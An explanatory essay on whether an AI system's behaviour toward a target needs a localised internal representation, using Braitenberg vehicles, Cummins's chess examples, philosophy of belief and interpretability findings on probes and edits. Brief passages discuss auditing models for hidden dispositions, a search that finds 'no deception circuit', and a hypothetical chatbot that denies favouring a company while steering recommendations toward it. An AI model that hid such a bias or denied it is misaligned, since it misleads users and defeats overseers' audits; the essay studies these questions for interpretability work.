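# Whether AI behaviours toward targets require localised internal representations of those targets

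## What does it mean for a behaviour to have a target and for a representation to have a location?

Artificial intelligence systems often behave in ways that single out a particular thing. A game-playing agent heads for a piece of cheese in a maze, wherever it starts. A chatbot may recommend one company's products more often than their merits explain, or defer to one person's instructions but not another's. The *target* of a behaviour is the thing the system seeks, favours, avoids or defers to. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in that way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions currently hold. Philosophers of mind and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, ask what such a disposition requires inside a system. Some hold that an identifiable component must stand for the target. Others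 hold that the disposition can be spread through the whole system, or can depend on how the system interacts with its surroundings.

A simple simulated cart is enough to raise the problem. It has two wheels at the back and two light sensors at the front. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the brighter the light at the sensor, the faster that wheel turns. If a lamp stands to the left, the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns left, toward the lamp. The design is vehicle 2B in Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, shows its path beside that of vehicle 2A, which moves away from the light. The vehicles differ only in their wiring, since each sensor in 2A drives the wheel on its own side.

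### Four claims about the inside

What must be true inside the cart for it to keep approaching the lamp? Philosophers have asked a similar question about ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains how David Lewis built this idea into a definition in 1997. On his account, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. B need not be confined to a separate part of the thing, since the vase's atomic structure runs throughout the glass.

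Philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has such a basis. For a program, whose outputs follow from its code, its stored numbers and its inputs, an internal cause is easy to grant. It is also the weakest of four claims that are easy to run together:

1. Something inside the system causes the behaviour.
2. Some internal state represents the target.
3. That state sits in one small, separable part of the system.
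4. The whole attitude, meaning the target together with the favouring or avoiding, sits in one such part.

Each can be true while the next is false. The cart has an internal cause, since the crossed wires make it approach, but it is hard to find anything in it that represents the lamp. The sensors respond to brightness from any source. And no state in the cart stands for the fact that turning toward the brighter side brings it closer, although the wiring exploits that fact. (The philosopher Robert Cummins's term for information of this kind is *inexplicit information*.)

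If a neural network and a camera replaced the wires, the network might encode the lamp's position only as a pattern over thousands of units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for doors and walls. The system would then have a *distributed representation* of the lamp, which no small part of the system holds on its own.

Suppose instead that one memory cell holds the lamp's bearing. Two carts could store the same number in that cell, while one steers toward the bearing and the other away from it. The target is then localised in both carts, but the liking or disliking lies in the steering code, which could be distributed to any extent. Braitenberg's vehicles 2A and 2B are a starker example, because they have identical sensors and opposite attitudes. A switch that swapped a vehicle's wires would turn approach into avoidance, so a single part would control the sign of the attitude while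 containing no information about lamps.

In language models too, representing something is not the same as having an attitude to it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Goldstein and Levinstein as cautious, accepting that these models have robust internal representations but doubting that the representations amount to beliefs, partly because the models' outputs change with the wording of the prompt.

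### Vehicle and content

The lamp is across the room, but any representation the cart has of it is in the cart. Philosophers call the physical or computational state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the vehicle is ink and the content is terrain.

Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, finds this ambiguity in two influential papers, where a feature is sometimes something inside the network that weights connect to other things, and sometimes a property of the picture, such as a dog's head. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the two senses belong to different research questions. One is which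 contents a model represents, for example whether it represents properties of its user. The other is which vehicles carry those contents.

Only the vehicle of a representation, the thing that carries its content, has a location, and its structure need not match that of the content. A photograph can represent one face with a million grains. Even if a behaviour has a single target, such as one named person, that is therefore no reason to expect a single internal item to represent it.

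### The parts of a network

In a neural network, weights or activations could serve as vehicles. A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, and of *weights*, the numerical strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights. When the network runs, each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result, called its *activation*, to the next layer. The weights normally stay the same between runs, but the network computes new activations for each input.

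Most language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. After three layers the stream is

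h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃),

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, each *a* is the output of a layer's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and each *m* is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each token separately. Nothing in this sum ties a contribution to the layer where a researcher happens to measure it. What layer 2 wrote can still be there at layer 20, unless something in between cancels it.

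Researchers often look for contents in *directions* through the space of activations instead of in single units. If two units have activations 3 and 4, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Neither unit has the value 5, but a single coordinate does if we rotate the axes so that one lies along that direction. Whether this rotation is legitimate depends on where in the network we do it. Inside a perceptron's hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the individual units are special. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream picks out the individual axes, and rotating them preserves the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes that vehicles can be quite abstract, and are not in general single neurons or even sets of neurons.

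### Carrying information and using it

A state needs more than a correlation with something to count as a vehicle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four properties that an internal state may have. It may carry information, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. The information may be useful for the system's task. It may be in a format that later stages can use. And the system may actually use it, so that the state has downstream effects.

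Information in a neural state can be easy to read without being useful for a task, or the reverse. A rat searching for food may have a neural state that tracks the texture of the maze walls. However easy that information is to read, it does not help the rat find a route, though it would help a rat looking for a place to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful for many tasks, but simple readers can extract it only after much further processing.

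Researchers use "representation" in looser and stricter senses along this scale. In the loosest sense, a heart rate represents excitement. Baker and colleagues don't rank the senses, since each serves some kind of research, but explaining why a system behaves as it does requires the strict sense, in which a state carries information about the target and the system uses that state to stand for the target. In the review's informal poll of visitors to a conference poster, some respondents thought about representations in a stricter sense than the one they used in their publications, and none did the reverse. A published statement that a network "represents" something may therefore mean only that someone could decode it from the network.

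Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of error. If the cart charges at a mirror, a state that represents the lamp must count as wrong about where the lamp is, rather than as a correct representation of lamps-or-reflections. Theories of representation usually explain what makes the state wrong by appealing to its function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do.

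Real networks can contain information at a given location that they don't use there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid and keeps one vector for each square of the image. They used probes (small classifiers that learn to recover a property from activations) to read the count, and tested whether the network used those activations by copying them from its run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, a probe on a square containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the activations of one shape could change the answer from 1 to 2. The final-layer result is stronger evidence, because a weak probe shows only that a simple classifier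 can't recover the count, and the middle-layer activations evidently carried some information about it.

Studies of language models have found similar results. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one condition, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for truth and falsehood in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split what it read into many small features. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Removing features that both relied on flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. A researcher who located a target with a probe alone could well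 have located something the behaviour does not depend on.

### Localised in what, and when?

"Localised" means confined to a small, separable part, so its meaning depends on the kind of part, such as a unit or a direction. The reading of 5 in the example above is both localised in one direction and distributed over two units. Williams and colleagues argue that no decomposition of a network is the single true one, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

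Suppose a model's activations are averaged over prompts where it favours some company, and again over prompts where it does not. The difference between the two averages is a direction unless they are exactly equal, so finding such a direction is not in itself evidence of localisation. It would be evidence if changing the activations along that direction altered the model's treatment of the company and left most other behaviour alone. A localisation claim therefore depends more on whether the representation is separable than on whether it is small.

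A cart shut in a dark cupboard is still disposed to approach lamps, since a thing's dispositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, do not seem to depend on what it actually does. But while the cart is in the cupboard, none of its activations has anything to do with a lamp. The standing disposition lies in the wiring or, for a network, in the weights, while an active representation appears only during a run, when those weights process a suitable input. The weights responsible and the representation they produce can also differ in extent. Weights scattered over every layer might produce one clean direction at one token, and a change to a single weight matrix can alter activations in every later layer. Even a correct location may not last through further training, because the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, as Barez and colleagues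 report.

### What depends on the answer

An auditor who wants to find a disposition by inspection, before the system acts on it, needs to find more than a representation of the target. A state that represents a company shows that the model registers the company, but the same state could occur in a model that favours the company, disparages it or treats it fairly. Inspecting one part of the model would distinguish these cases only if the whole attitude were localised there.

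An edit can remove a disposition only if the disposition is separable from the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can hold the same information redundantly in many components, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Early methods for editing facts in a model's weights substantially damaged its general abilities. More recent methods have largely reduced these side effects, so targeted edits are possible for at least some contents. However, an edit to one of several redundant copies may still leave the disposition in place.

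The hardest case is a search that finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, and they recommend that such reports state exactly what the search covered. But even a team that inspected every component one at a time could miss a disposition that exists only in how the components work together. If dispositions toward targets required localised representations, a complete and competent search that found none would show that the system had no such disposition. Otherwise, the system could still pursue a target the next time it runs.

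## Can a system act toward a target that nothing inside it represents?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for predicting its play, since opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett saw nothing in the program that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", although it explicitly represented many other things.

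He told the story in 1977, in a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor held that believing or wanting something consists in having an internal representation with that meaning, which plays the role of a belief or a want in one's mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes an obvious difficulty. You believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, yet probably nothing in your head had that content until you read this sentence. Fodor's answer was to restrict the theory to attitudes that do causal work in a mental process, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program is a problem even for the restricted theory because, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, the program acts on its apparent belief about its queen, unlike you with your belief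 about Jupiter.

Dennett defines an explicit representation as a physically structured object that is in the right place in a system, has an interpretation, and can be read by some mechanism in the system (quoted in Chandler, 2000, *On Being Inexplicit*). Chandler adds that philosophers generally want this definition to exclude a neural network's connection weights, because the network cannot reason with the information stored in them or judge whether it is true.

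### What the chess program might contain

Cummins (1986) begins *Inexplicit Information* by warning that a program can construct a goal at run time that appears nowhere in its code. Suppose his chess program, CHESS, has a rule to construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever circumstance C holds. The rule does not mention the queen. But if C usually holds early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running system will construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN and act on it. Cummins thinks programmers can easily write such rules by accident, but finds the case boring because the goal is still explicit in the running system. Similarly, someone studying a neural network might search the weights for a target that appears only in the activations, and only on certain inputs.

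Cummins therefore stipulates that CHESS never constructs the goal. The programmer's remark could then mean only that CHESS plays *as if* it had the goal. Cummins pursues a more ambitious reading, on which information to the effect that the queen should come out early really is in the system and helps to explain its play, although no state has that content. (He allows information to be false, as this advice about queens presumably is.)

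A program can carry information in the order of its steps. For example, a program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, because it could not otherwise have got that far. Its memory need not contain a record of this. Cummins calls such information *control-implicit* and thinks almost every computer program has some.

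CHESS could make early queen moves because of a procedure meant to prevent them. Suppose it evaluates moves with its lowest-rated pieces first, and goes on to a stronger piece only if it has found no acceptable move. The programmer designed the scoring routine mainly for the middle and end of the game, and it gives a lot of credit for aggression. Say a move needs 50 points to be acceptable. In the opening, when aggressive moves are hard to find, the best pawn move might score 20, the best knight move 35 and the best bishop move 40. CHESS rejects them all, reaches the queen, finds a move worth 55 and plays it. Going on to the queen amounts to assuming that no other piece has an aggressive enough move, and CHESS does this much too early in the game. Cummins says this comes close to Dennett's description.

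Other information depends on the surroundings as well. Directions from your house to Cummins's might consist entirely of left and right turns, with intersections and houses to count. Following them would get you there, so in some sense they specify where he lives. But they do not contain his address, and you could not deduce it from them even if you knew where your own house was. Given a similar list that leads to Paul's house, you could not tell whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place without walking both routes or tracing them on a detailed map. Cummins calls this information *domain-implicit* because it depends on the streets as much as on the directions.

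In the corresponding version of CHESS, the programmer has supplied poor tactics for seizing the centre of the board. Strong opponents exploit them to reach positions where CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. The opponents vary, but CHESS plays the same way each time, so good players respond similarly and CHESS brings out its queen. The factors inside CHESS that contribute to this have nothing to do with the queen. Cummins remarks that the goal is really the opponents', but he still counts the flaw as a flaw in the program, just as you could complain about his directions if they took you to the bus depot.

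A chatbot could come to favour a company in a similar way. Suppose it recommends whichever product has the most detailed reviews, and one company pays people to write long, detailed reviews of its products. The chatbot will reliably favour that company, even though nothing inside it represents the company as deserving preference and only the company has the goal of promoting itself.

CHESS might also just contain the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN, and execute it without representing it. Cummins illustrates the difference between executing and representing a rule with FIXIT, an imaginary program that diagnoses broken appliances. An expert has a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. A novice has no such rule, but believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and works out what to do from this belief. The novice is slower and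 makes different mistakes, but the belief is more versatile. Someone who wanted to make sure that a machine would *not* start could use the belief to infer that they should unplug it, while the expert's rule wouldn't help.

FIXIT could store the expert's rule in memory, where it would count as something FIXIT knows. If the rule is instead one of the instructions in FIXIT's program, Cummins argues, FIXIT represents it only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH. Likewise, if CHESS executes an instruction that makes it deploy its queen early, it has only a behavioural disposition to do so.

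Cummins argues that CHESS does not represent the instruction, even though the program file is on the computer's disk. A different system, the interpreter, reads that file and represents the instructions so that CHESS can execute them. If engineers built CHESS directly into circuitry, no representation of the instruction would remain, and CHESS would play exactly as before.

All these versions of CHESS could play the same opening moves, but different changes would stop them from bringing the queen out early. Giving less credit for aggression would stop the version whose queen moves result from the order of evaluation. The version with poor tactics for the centre would stop if its opponents did not exploit that weakness. Neither change would affect the version with the explicit instruction, and only in the version that Cummins finds boring could someone delete the goal from memory before CHESS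 moved.

### Does the program believe anything about its queen?

Cummins thinks CHESS does not believe that its queen should come out early. He says a belief must at least be a representation that exists in the system at run time, that the system can use as a premise in reasoning, and that can be assessed against evidence. CHESS's record of the position can meet these conditions, at least if CHESS can learn. The instruction about the queen does not, because CHESS has no access to it. The programmer who wrote the instruction held the belief, and CHESS only does what someone who held it would do.

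Fodor's defenders answer Dennett in much the same way. They hold that the representations a mind manipulates must be explicit, but the rules for manipulating them need not be. A rule has to be explicit only if the system consults it, and CHESS never consults a rule about moving its queen early. Some rules in any computing device have to be built into the hardware, so they cannot all be explicit. People also reason by rules of logic that they have never formulated.

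This reply protects Fodor's theory by denying that CHESS has a belief in the strict sense, but it grants everything Dennett said about how CHESS plays: CHESS has a stable tendency, an opponent can exploit it, and no internal state need have the corresponding content. Both sides therefore agree that such a disposition does not require a representation of what it tends toward. They disagree over whether to call it a belief. Dispositionalists, who hold that an attitude simply is a suitable pattern of dispositions, have less reason than Cummins to withhold the word.

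On Chandler's account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of producing that outcome and no desire-like state inside the system prompts the behaviour. For example, some fungi prey on roundworms. When a worm rubs against one, the fungus forms a small loop that strangles it, and it seems natural to say that the fungus does this because it wants to eat the worm. The appeal to function also keeps such accounts from applying too widely. In a parallel account of tacit belief, it rules out the claim that planets believe Kepler's laws, because a planet's motion has no function that depends on those laws.

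The account suits fungi better than it suits CHESS. Chandler assumes that somebody designed CHESS to bring its queen out early, which is true if a programmer deliberately wrote that instruction. In Cummins's other versions, nobody designed CHESS to do this. The early queen moves are either a side effect of a scoring routine meant for later in the game or a weakness that opponents have discovered. A function-based account would imply that those versions do not want their queens out, although they bring them out just as reliably. For a trained network, it would similarly matter whether training had rewarded a disposition or produced it by accident, and one often can't tell which from the disposition itself.

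In any version of the chess case, CHESS has to keep track of where its queen is in order to move it. So if the target of the behaviour is the queen, CHESS represents the target, though not the outcome of having the queen out early. The case therefore counts against the idea that a whole attitude must have an internal representation, but not against the more modest idea that a system must represent the *object* it acts on. A counterexample to the more modest idea requires a simpler machine.

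### Vehicles and robots

The light-seeking cart is one of a series of vehicles that the neuroscientist Braitenberg designed as thought experiments. In the simplest, one sensor controls the speed of one motor. The next few have two of each and differ only in whether the wires cross and whether a signal speeds the motor up or slows it down. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex collect Braitenberg's descriptions of their behaviour and the mischievous names he gave their characters.

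| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Behaviour near a lamp | Braitenberg's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Uncrossed | Speeds it up | Turns away and hurries off | Coward |
| 2B | Crossed | Speeds it up | Turns toward the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
| 3A | Uncrossed | Slows it down | Turns toward the lamp and stops, facing it | Loving |
| 3B | Crossed | Slows it down | Lingers facing away, and leaves if a stronger source draws it | Explorer |

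Vehicle 3A shows how much the sign of the connection matters. If the lamp is on its left, the left sensor receives more light and slows the left wheel more than the right one, so the vehicle turns left. As it gets closer, both wheels slow until it stops in front of the lamp. Nothing in the vehicle measures the distance to the lamp or records that it has arrived.

Braitenberg then added sensors for temperature, oxygen and organic matter. The resulting vehicle, 3C, turns away from hot places and charges at light bulbs, and he wrote that one could not help admitting that it had a system of values. In vehicle 4A, the motor speeds up as the signal grows to a certain point, then slows down as it grows further. Such a vehicle may head for a lamp, veer off when the light becomes too strong, then circle back and do the same again. According to the Sussex notes, nobody can predict the behaviour that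 connections of this kind produce without running the vehicle. Similarly, one has to follow Cummins's directions to find out where they lead.

None of these vehicles represents a lamp, since their sensors respond to any bright source and nothing in the vehicle is in error when that source is a bonfire. So a system's behaviour can reliably single out an object that nothing inside the system represents, as long as the object is the main source of the relevant signal nearby.

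Real robots can work on a related principle. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, objected to the usual design of the time, in which separate units for perception, planning and action passed representations to one another. His robots instead ran many activity producers in parallel, each of which connected perception to action by itself and interacted little with the others. He reported that they operated without supervision in ordinary offices, which are much more cluttered than a floor with one lamp.

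Brooks's result most directly concerns *central* representation: a robot can evidently behave sensibly without a store of representations that all its parts use. It doesn't follow that the robot has no representations at all. An activity producer that steers around chairs could keep an internal state that tracks the nearest chair and use it to steer. The robot would then represent the chair, but only within that activity producer and for that purpose.

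A system can also store memory outside itself. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of robotics course notes from Brown University, mentions Braitenberg's point that a vehicle can store information by leaving marks in the sand. As long as the marks remain, the vehicle can follow its own trail back to a starting point it can no longer detect, even though nothing inside it specifies where that point is.

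### The charge of rigidity

According to the Sussex notes, the great weakness of Braitenberg's vehicles is that they easily get stuck in corners. If a lamp is behind a glass wall, a type 2B vehicle will drive into the glass and keep pushing, because its sensors still respond to the light ahead. A person who wanted to reach the lamp would look for a door. A defender of representation could therefore reply that these machines do not really seek anything, and that a system that did would need an internal representation of what it sought.

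Part of this reply is hasty, because whether a robot gets stuck is poor evidence of whether a representation is present. The Brown notes suggest ways of freeing a robot that keeps repeating itself in a corner, such as adding a little randomness to its movements, or a timer that breaks off any routine that has run for too long. Neither represents anything in the room. But a timer helps only with repetition. If the floor turned to ice, the wheels would slip and the vehicle would need a further modification, because its design assumes that wheels behave as they do on ordinary floors. The Brown notes remark that knowledge in this procedural form can be hard to extract or extend.

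Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe more exactly the kind of flexibility that a timer lacks. They treat goals as representations that characteristically steer behaviour toward whatever is likely to achieve them, and that combine systematically with other goals and with new knowledge. They do not present these two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal, but each suggests a test.

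In some experiments, rats learn to find water at a certain place in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water and gives the rats very little further training. If a rat stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute its behaviour to habit. Psychologists call this manipulation *reward devaluation*, because an outcome that used to be rewarding no longer is.

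Vehicle 2B would pass a careless version of the test. When someone moves the lamp, the vehicle turns toward its new position at once, without any training, because its sensors respond directly to the light. The rat experiment is therefore informative only if the rat cannot see or smell the water from the point where it chooses its path. A stricter version would leave the reward where it was and change its value to the rat. The experimenter might give the rat the same food in a different cage and then make the rat ill. If the rat no longer runs to the food when it returns to the maze, although it has never found anything bad there, it must have connected what it learned in the cage with what it already knew about the path. The food is what links the two, and it is difficult to see how the rat could make that connection unless some internal state stood for the food.

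A similar test is whether a system changes its behaviour when it learns of a new means to its target. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching helps, and adds stretching to the training routine. CHESS would probably fail this test. If the fact that strong opponents punish early queen moves were added to its memory, CHESS would carry on as before in all of Cummins's inexplicit versions, because nothing connects that fact with the scoring routine, the tactics or the instruction. Cummins's conditions for belief explain this, since information that a system cannot use as a premise cannot combine with anything else the system learns.

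The other test concerns combinations of goals. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat may have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the rat starts at (0, 0), the big cheese is at (0, 10), the blue one at (−4, 5) and the pink one at (4, 5). The best route to the big cheese goes left through the blue cheese for the first goal and right through the pink cheese for the second. If we average the two routes point by point, the rat walks straight to the big cheese. Halfway along, it is at (0, 5), 4 units from each small cheese, so it misses both. A rat that wanted all three would go to one small cheese, then the other, then the big one. This route is about 20.8 units long instead of 10, and it is not an average of any routes the rat took before.

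A system that holds its dispositions only as separate connections from sensors to motors can easily average its responses to different targets. If a type 2B vehicle starts exactly midway between two equally bright lamps, both wheels turn at the same speed and it drives between them. A designer could prevent this by adding a circuit that makes the vehicle visit one lamp and then the other, so pursuing several targets in a sensible order does not by itself require representing them. But the designer has to foresee each combination. Ten goals can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a system that represents the ten goals and can plan for any set of them needs no special arrangement for each combination.

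### Behaviours that need no represented target

A system's steering toward or away from something that keeps sending a signal to its sensors can be explained without a represented target. So can an outcome that follows regularly from the way a program works in stable surroundings, such as the early queen moves of the version with poor tactics. The same is true of many fixed habits, and of much behaviour that looks more sophisticated, as long as the designer or the training process has provided for the situations that arise. It is hard to say how much of a system's behaviour can be explained this way when it has trained on an enormous range of situations, because what looks like a response to new knowledge may be one the system has already learned.

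The case for a represented target is strongest when the target gives off no signal at the moment of choice and the system adjusts to something it has only just learned, in a way nobody prepared it for. Researchers have proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, but a model of the environment is not itself a representation of a target. Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a represented target than passing them is for one, because a rat that keeps running to the old location may well represent that location but not use the information that the water has gone.

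Passing the test also doesn't show exactly what the system represents. Abel and Ho point out that the goals of eating out less and of cooking at home more are different representations that can lead to much the same behaviour. They add that the second is a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Flexibility requires that the information be available to the parts of the system that need it, and a pattern over thousands of units could meet this requirement as well as a single memory cell could.

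One such test for the chatbot that favours a company is to tell it, during a conversation, that the company has just bought a rival brand. If the favouritism comes entirely from the length of the reviews, the chatbot should treat the rival's products as before. If it recommends them more often, even though their quality and reviews haven't changed, the most likely explanation is that something inside it represents the company.

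## Is an attitude an inner state or a pattern of dispositions?

Suppose the chatbot passes the test and starts recommending the rival brand's products. It then probably has both an internal state that represents the company and a stable tendency to recommend whatever the company sells. *Representationalists* would identify the favouritism with the internal state, because they hold that to believe, want or favour something is to have an inner representation that plays a certain role in the system. *Dispositionalists* would identify it with the tendency, because they hold that an attitude is a pattern of dispositions, whatever produces it. If dispositionalists are right, the chatbot could favour the company even if nothing inside it represented the company.

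### Attitudes as relations to representations

For Fodor, the relation between a thinker and the representation is computational, because the processes that operate on the representation respond to its form, as a calculator responds to voltage patterns rather than the numbers they stand for. You believe that the shop is open if a representation with that meaning is available to your reasoning as information, and you want it to be open if the same representation is available to your planning as a goal. Philosophers metaphorically call these roles the "belief box" and the "desire box".

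On Fodor's theory, anyone who can believe that the shop is open can also doubt it, hope for it or fear it because all four attitudes use the same representation. Thoughts also seem to have reusable parts, since people who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally think that the mouse sees the tiger. Your beliefs and hopes about a company would therefore share a component that stands for the company. This gives Fodor's followers a reason to expect a reusable internal representation of each target.

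In 2018 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum added evidence from experimental psychology. People told to pick the spades and clubs out of a deck are faster and more accurate than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the slower group represents its task with two negations and has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting. A dispositionalist can say that this group is disposed to sort slowly, but that only restates the finding.

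In another experiment, on unconscious inference, participants saw the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that appeared too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, though it might have if they had merely associated the two numbers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the inference depends on the logical form of a stored representation.

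Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a classic experiment from 1959, participants spent time turning knobs for no reason, and the experimenters asked them to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 for this later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while the $1 group eased their discomfort by coming to believe they had told the truth. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think beliefs are whatever states obey laws of this kind.

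The card experiment is good evidence that people represent their task and that the form of the representation matters. But a dispositionalist can accept this and still hold that a creature with the same dispositions and different machinery would have the same beliefs. The evidence also comes entirely from humans. Mandelbaum wrote, in a comment on the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Industrial Grade Realism About Beliefs* (2019), that he didn't think deep learning was a model of the human mind at all. So his conclusions don't automatically apply to language models.

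Representationalists of this kind are also less committed to a single location than talk of boxes suggests. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that their theory of what beliefs are implies nothing about how the mind stores them, and they favour the view that it stores them in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On the fragmented view, he stored these beliefs separately and never compared them. A chatbot could similarly represent a company in two places, using one representation for shopping advice and the other for news.

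### Attitudes as ways of living

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives an account of both beliefs and attitudes toward people and things, such as loving Tim, trusting Elena and hating jazz. His motto is that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way". If you value your marriage, you put time into working through its tensions, you don't seriously consider an affair, and you are alarmed if your spouse seems to cool toward you. The relevant dispositions include those to feel things and draw conclusions, as well as to act. They hold only when other things are equal, and you need not have all of them. Whether you have the attitude depends on how well you match the profile that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it.

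Personality traits seem to be patterns of dispositions. Extraverts like parties, talk a lot and take the lead in groups. Something in their brains must be responsible, but, as Schwitzgebel puts it, being an extravert doesn't require a switch set to "E" in a personality-settings box. In his view, believing that there is beer in the fridge doesn't require a stored sentence about beer either.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel calls his position *superficialism*. He holds that what someone believes depends entirely on surface facts, by which he means actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, along with the inferences that connect them. Brain states and the details of the brain's low-level architecture lie below the surface, and on this view they matter only because they support the pattern of surface facts.

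Schwitzgebel uses two imaginary cases to argue that whether someone has an attitude depends on their dispositions, not on their inner states. In the first, a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box, but Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are three feet tall at most and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be mad to say she believes the sentence. In the second, aliens from Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home loaded with molybdenum, and feel pleased when they get some. We know nothing about what is inside them, yet it seems natural to say that they value molybdenum over gold.

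Representationalists define the belief box by what its contents do, so they can deny that a sentence with no effect on what Andi says, expects or infers is in the box. The alien example is a better argument against them, because it would be strange to suspend judgement about what the aliens value until someone had dissected one. A representationalist might reply that we are confident about the aliens' values only because we assume that creatures with such flexible behaviour must represent molybdenum somehow. Even if so, our confidence evidently doesn't depend on how they represent it.

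In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel's main evidence from human life concerns people who seem to be in between believing something and not believing it. A mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes he smokes it or that she doesn't, because she has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that she believes both that he smokes it and that he doesn't. On their view, the two beliefs are stored in different fragments of her mind, and one controls what she says while the other produces her suspicion. This would explain her conflicting reactions, but those reactions alone aren't enough evidence that she has two stored beliefs.

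A chatbot that denies favouring a company but recommends the company's laptops whenever someone asks for one would be much like the mother. A representationalist would look for a separate state behind each response. A dispositionalist would first want to know exactly when each response occurs, and might then see no further question about what the chatbot's attitude really is.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also objects that representationalists cannot say which representation causes an action. If Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, the cause could be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles in the usual place. If the candidates differ in nine independent details, each with ten possible values, there are a billion of them, and Cynthia would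 readily agree to any of them. Someone who thinks that specific stored contents cause actions must hold that some exact subset of this billion caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd, and compares it to supposing that a single correct sentence could state the cause of the First World War.

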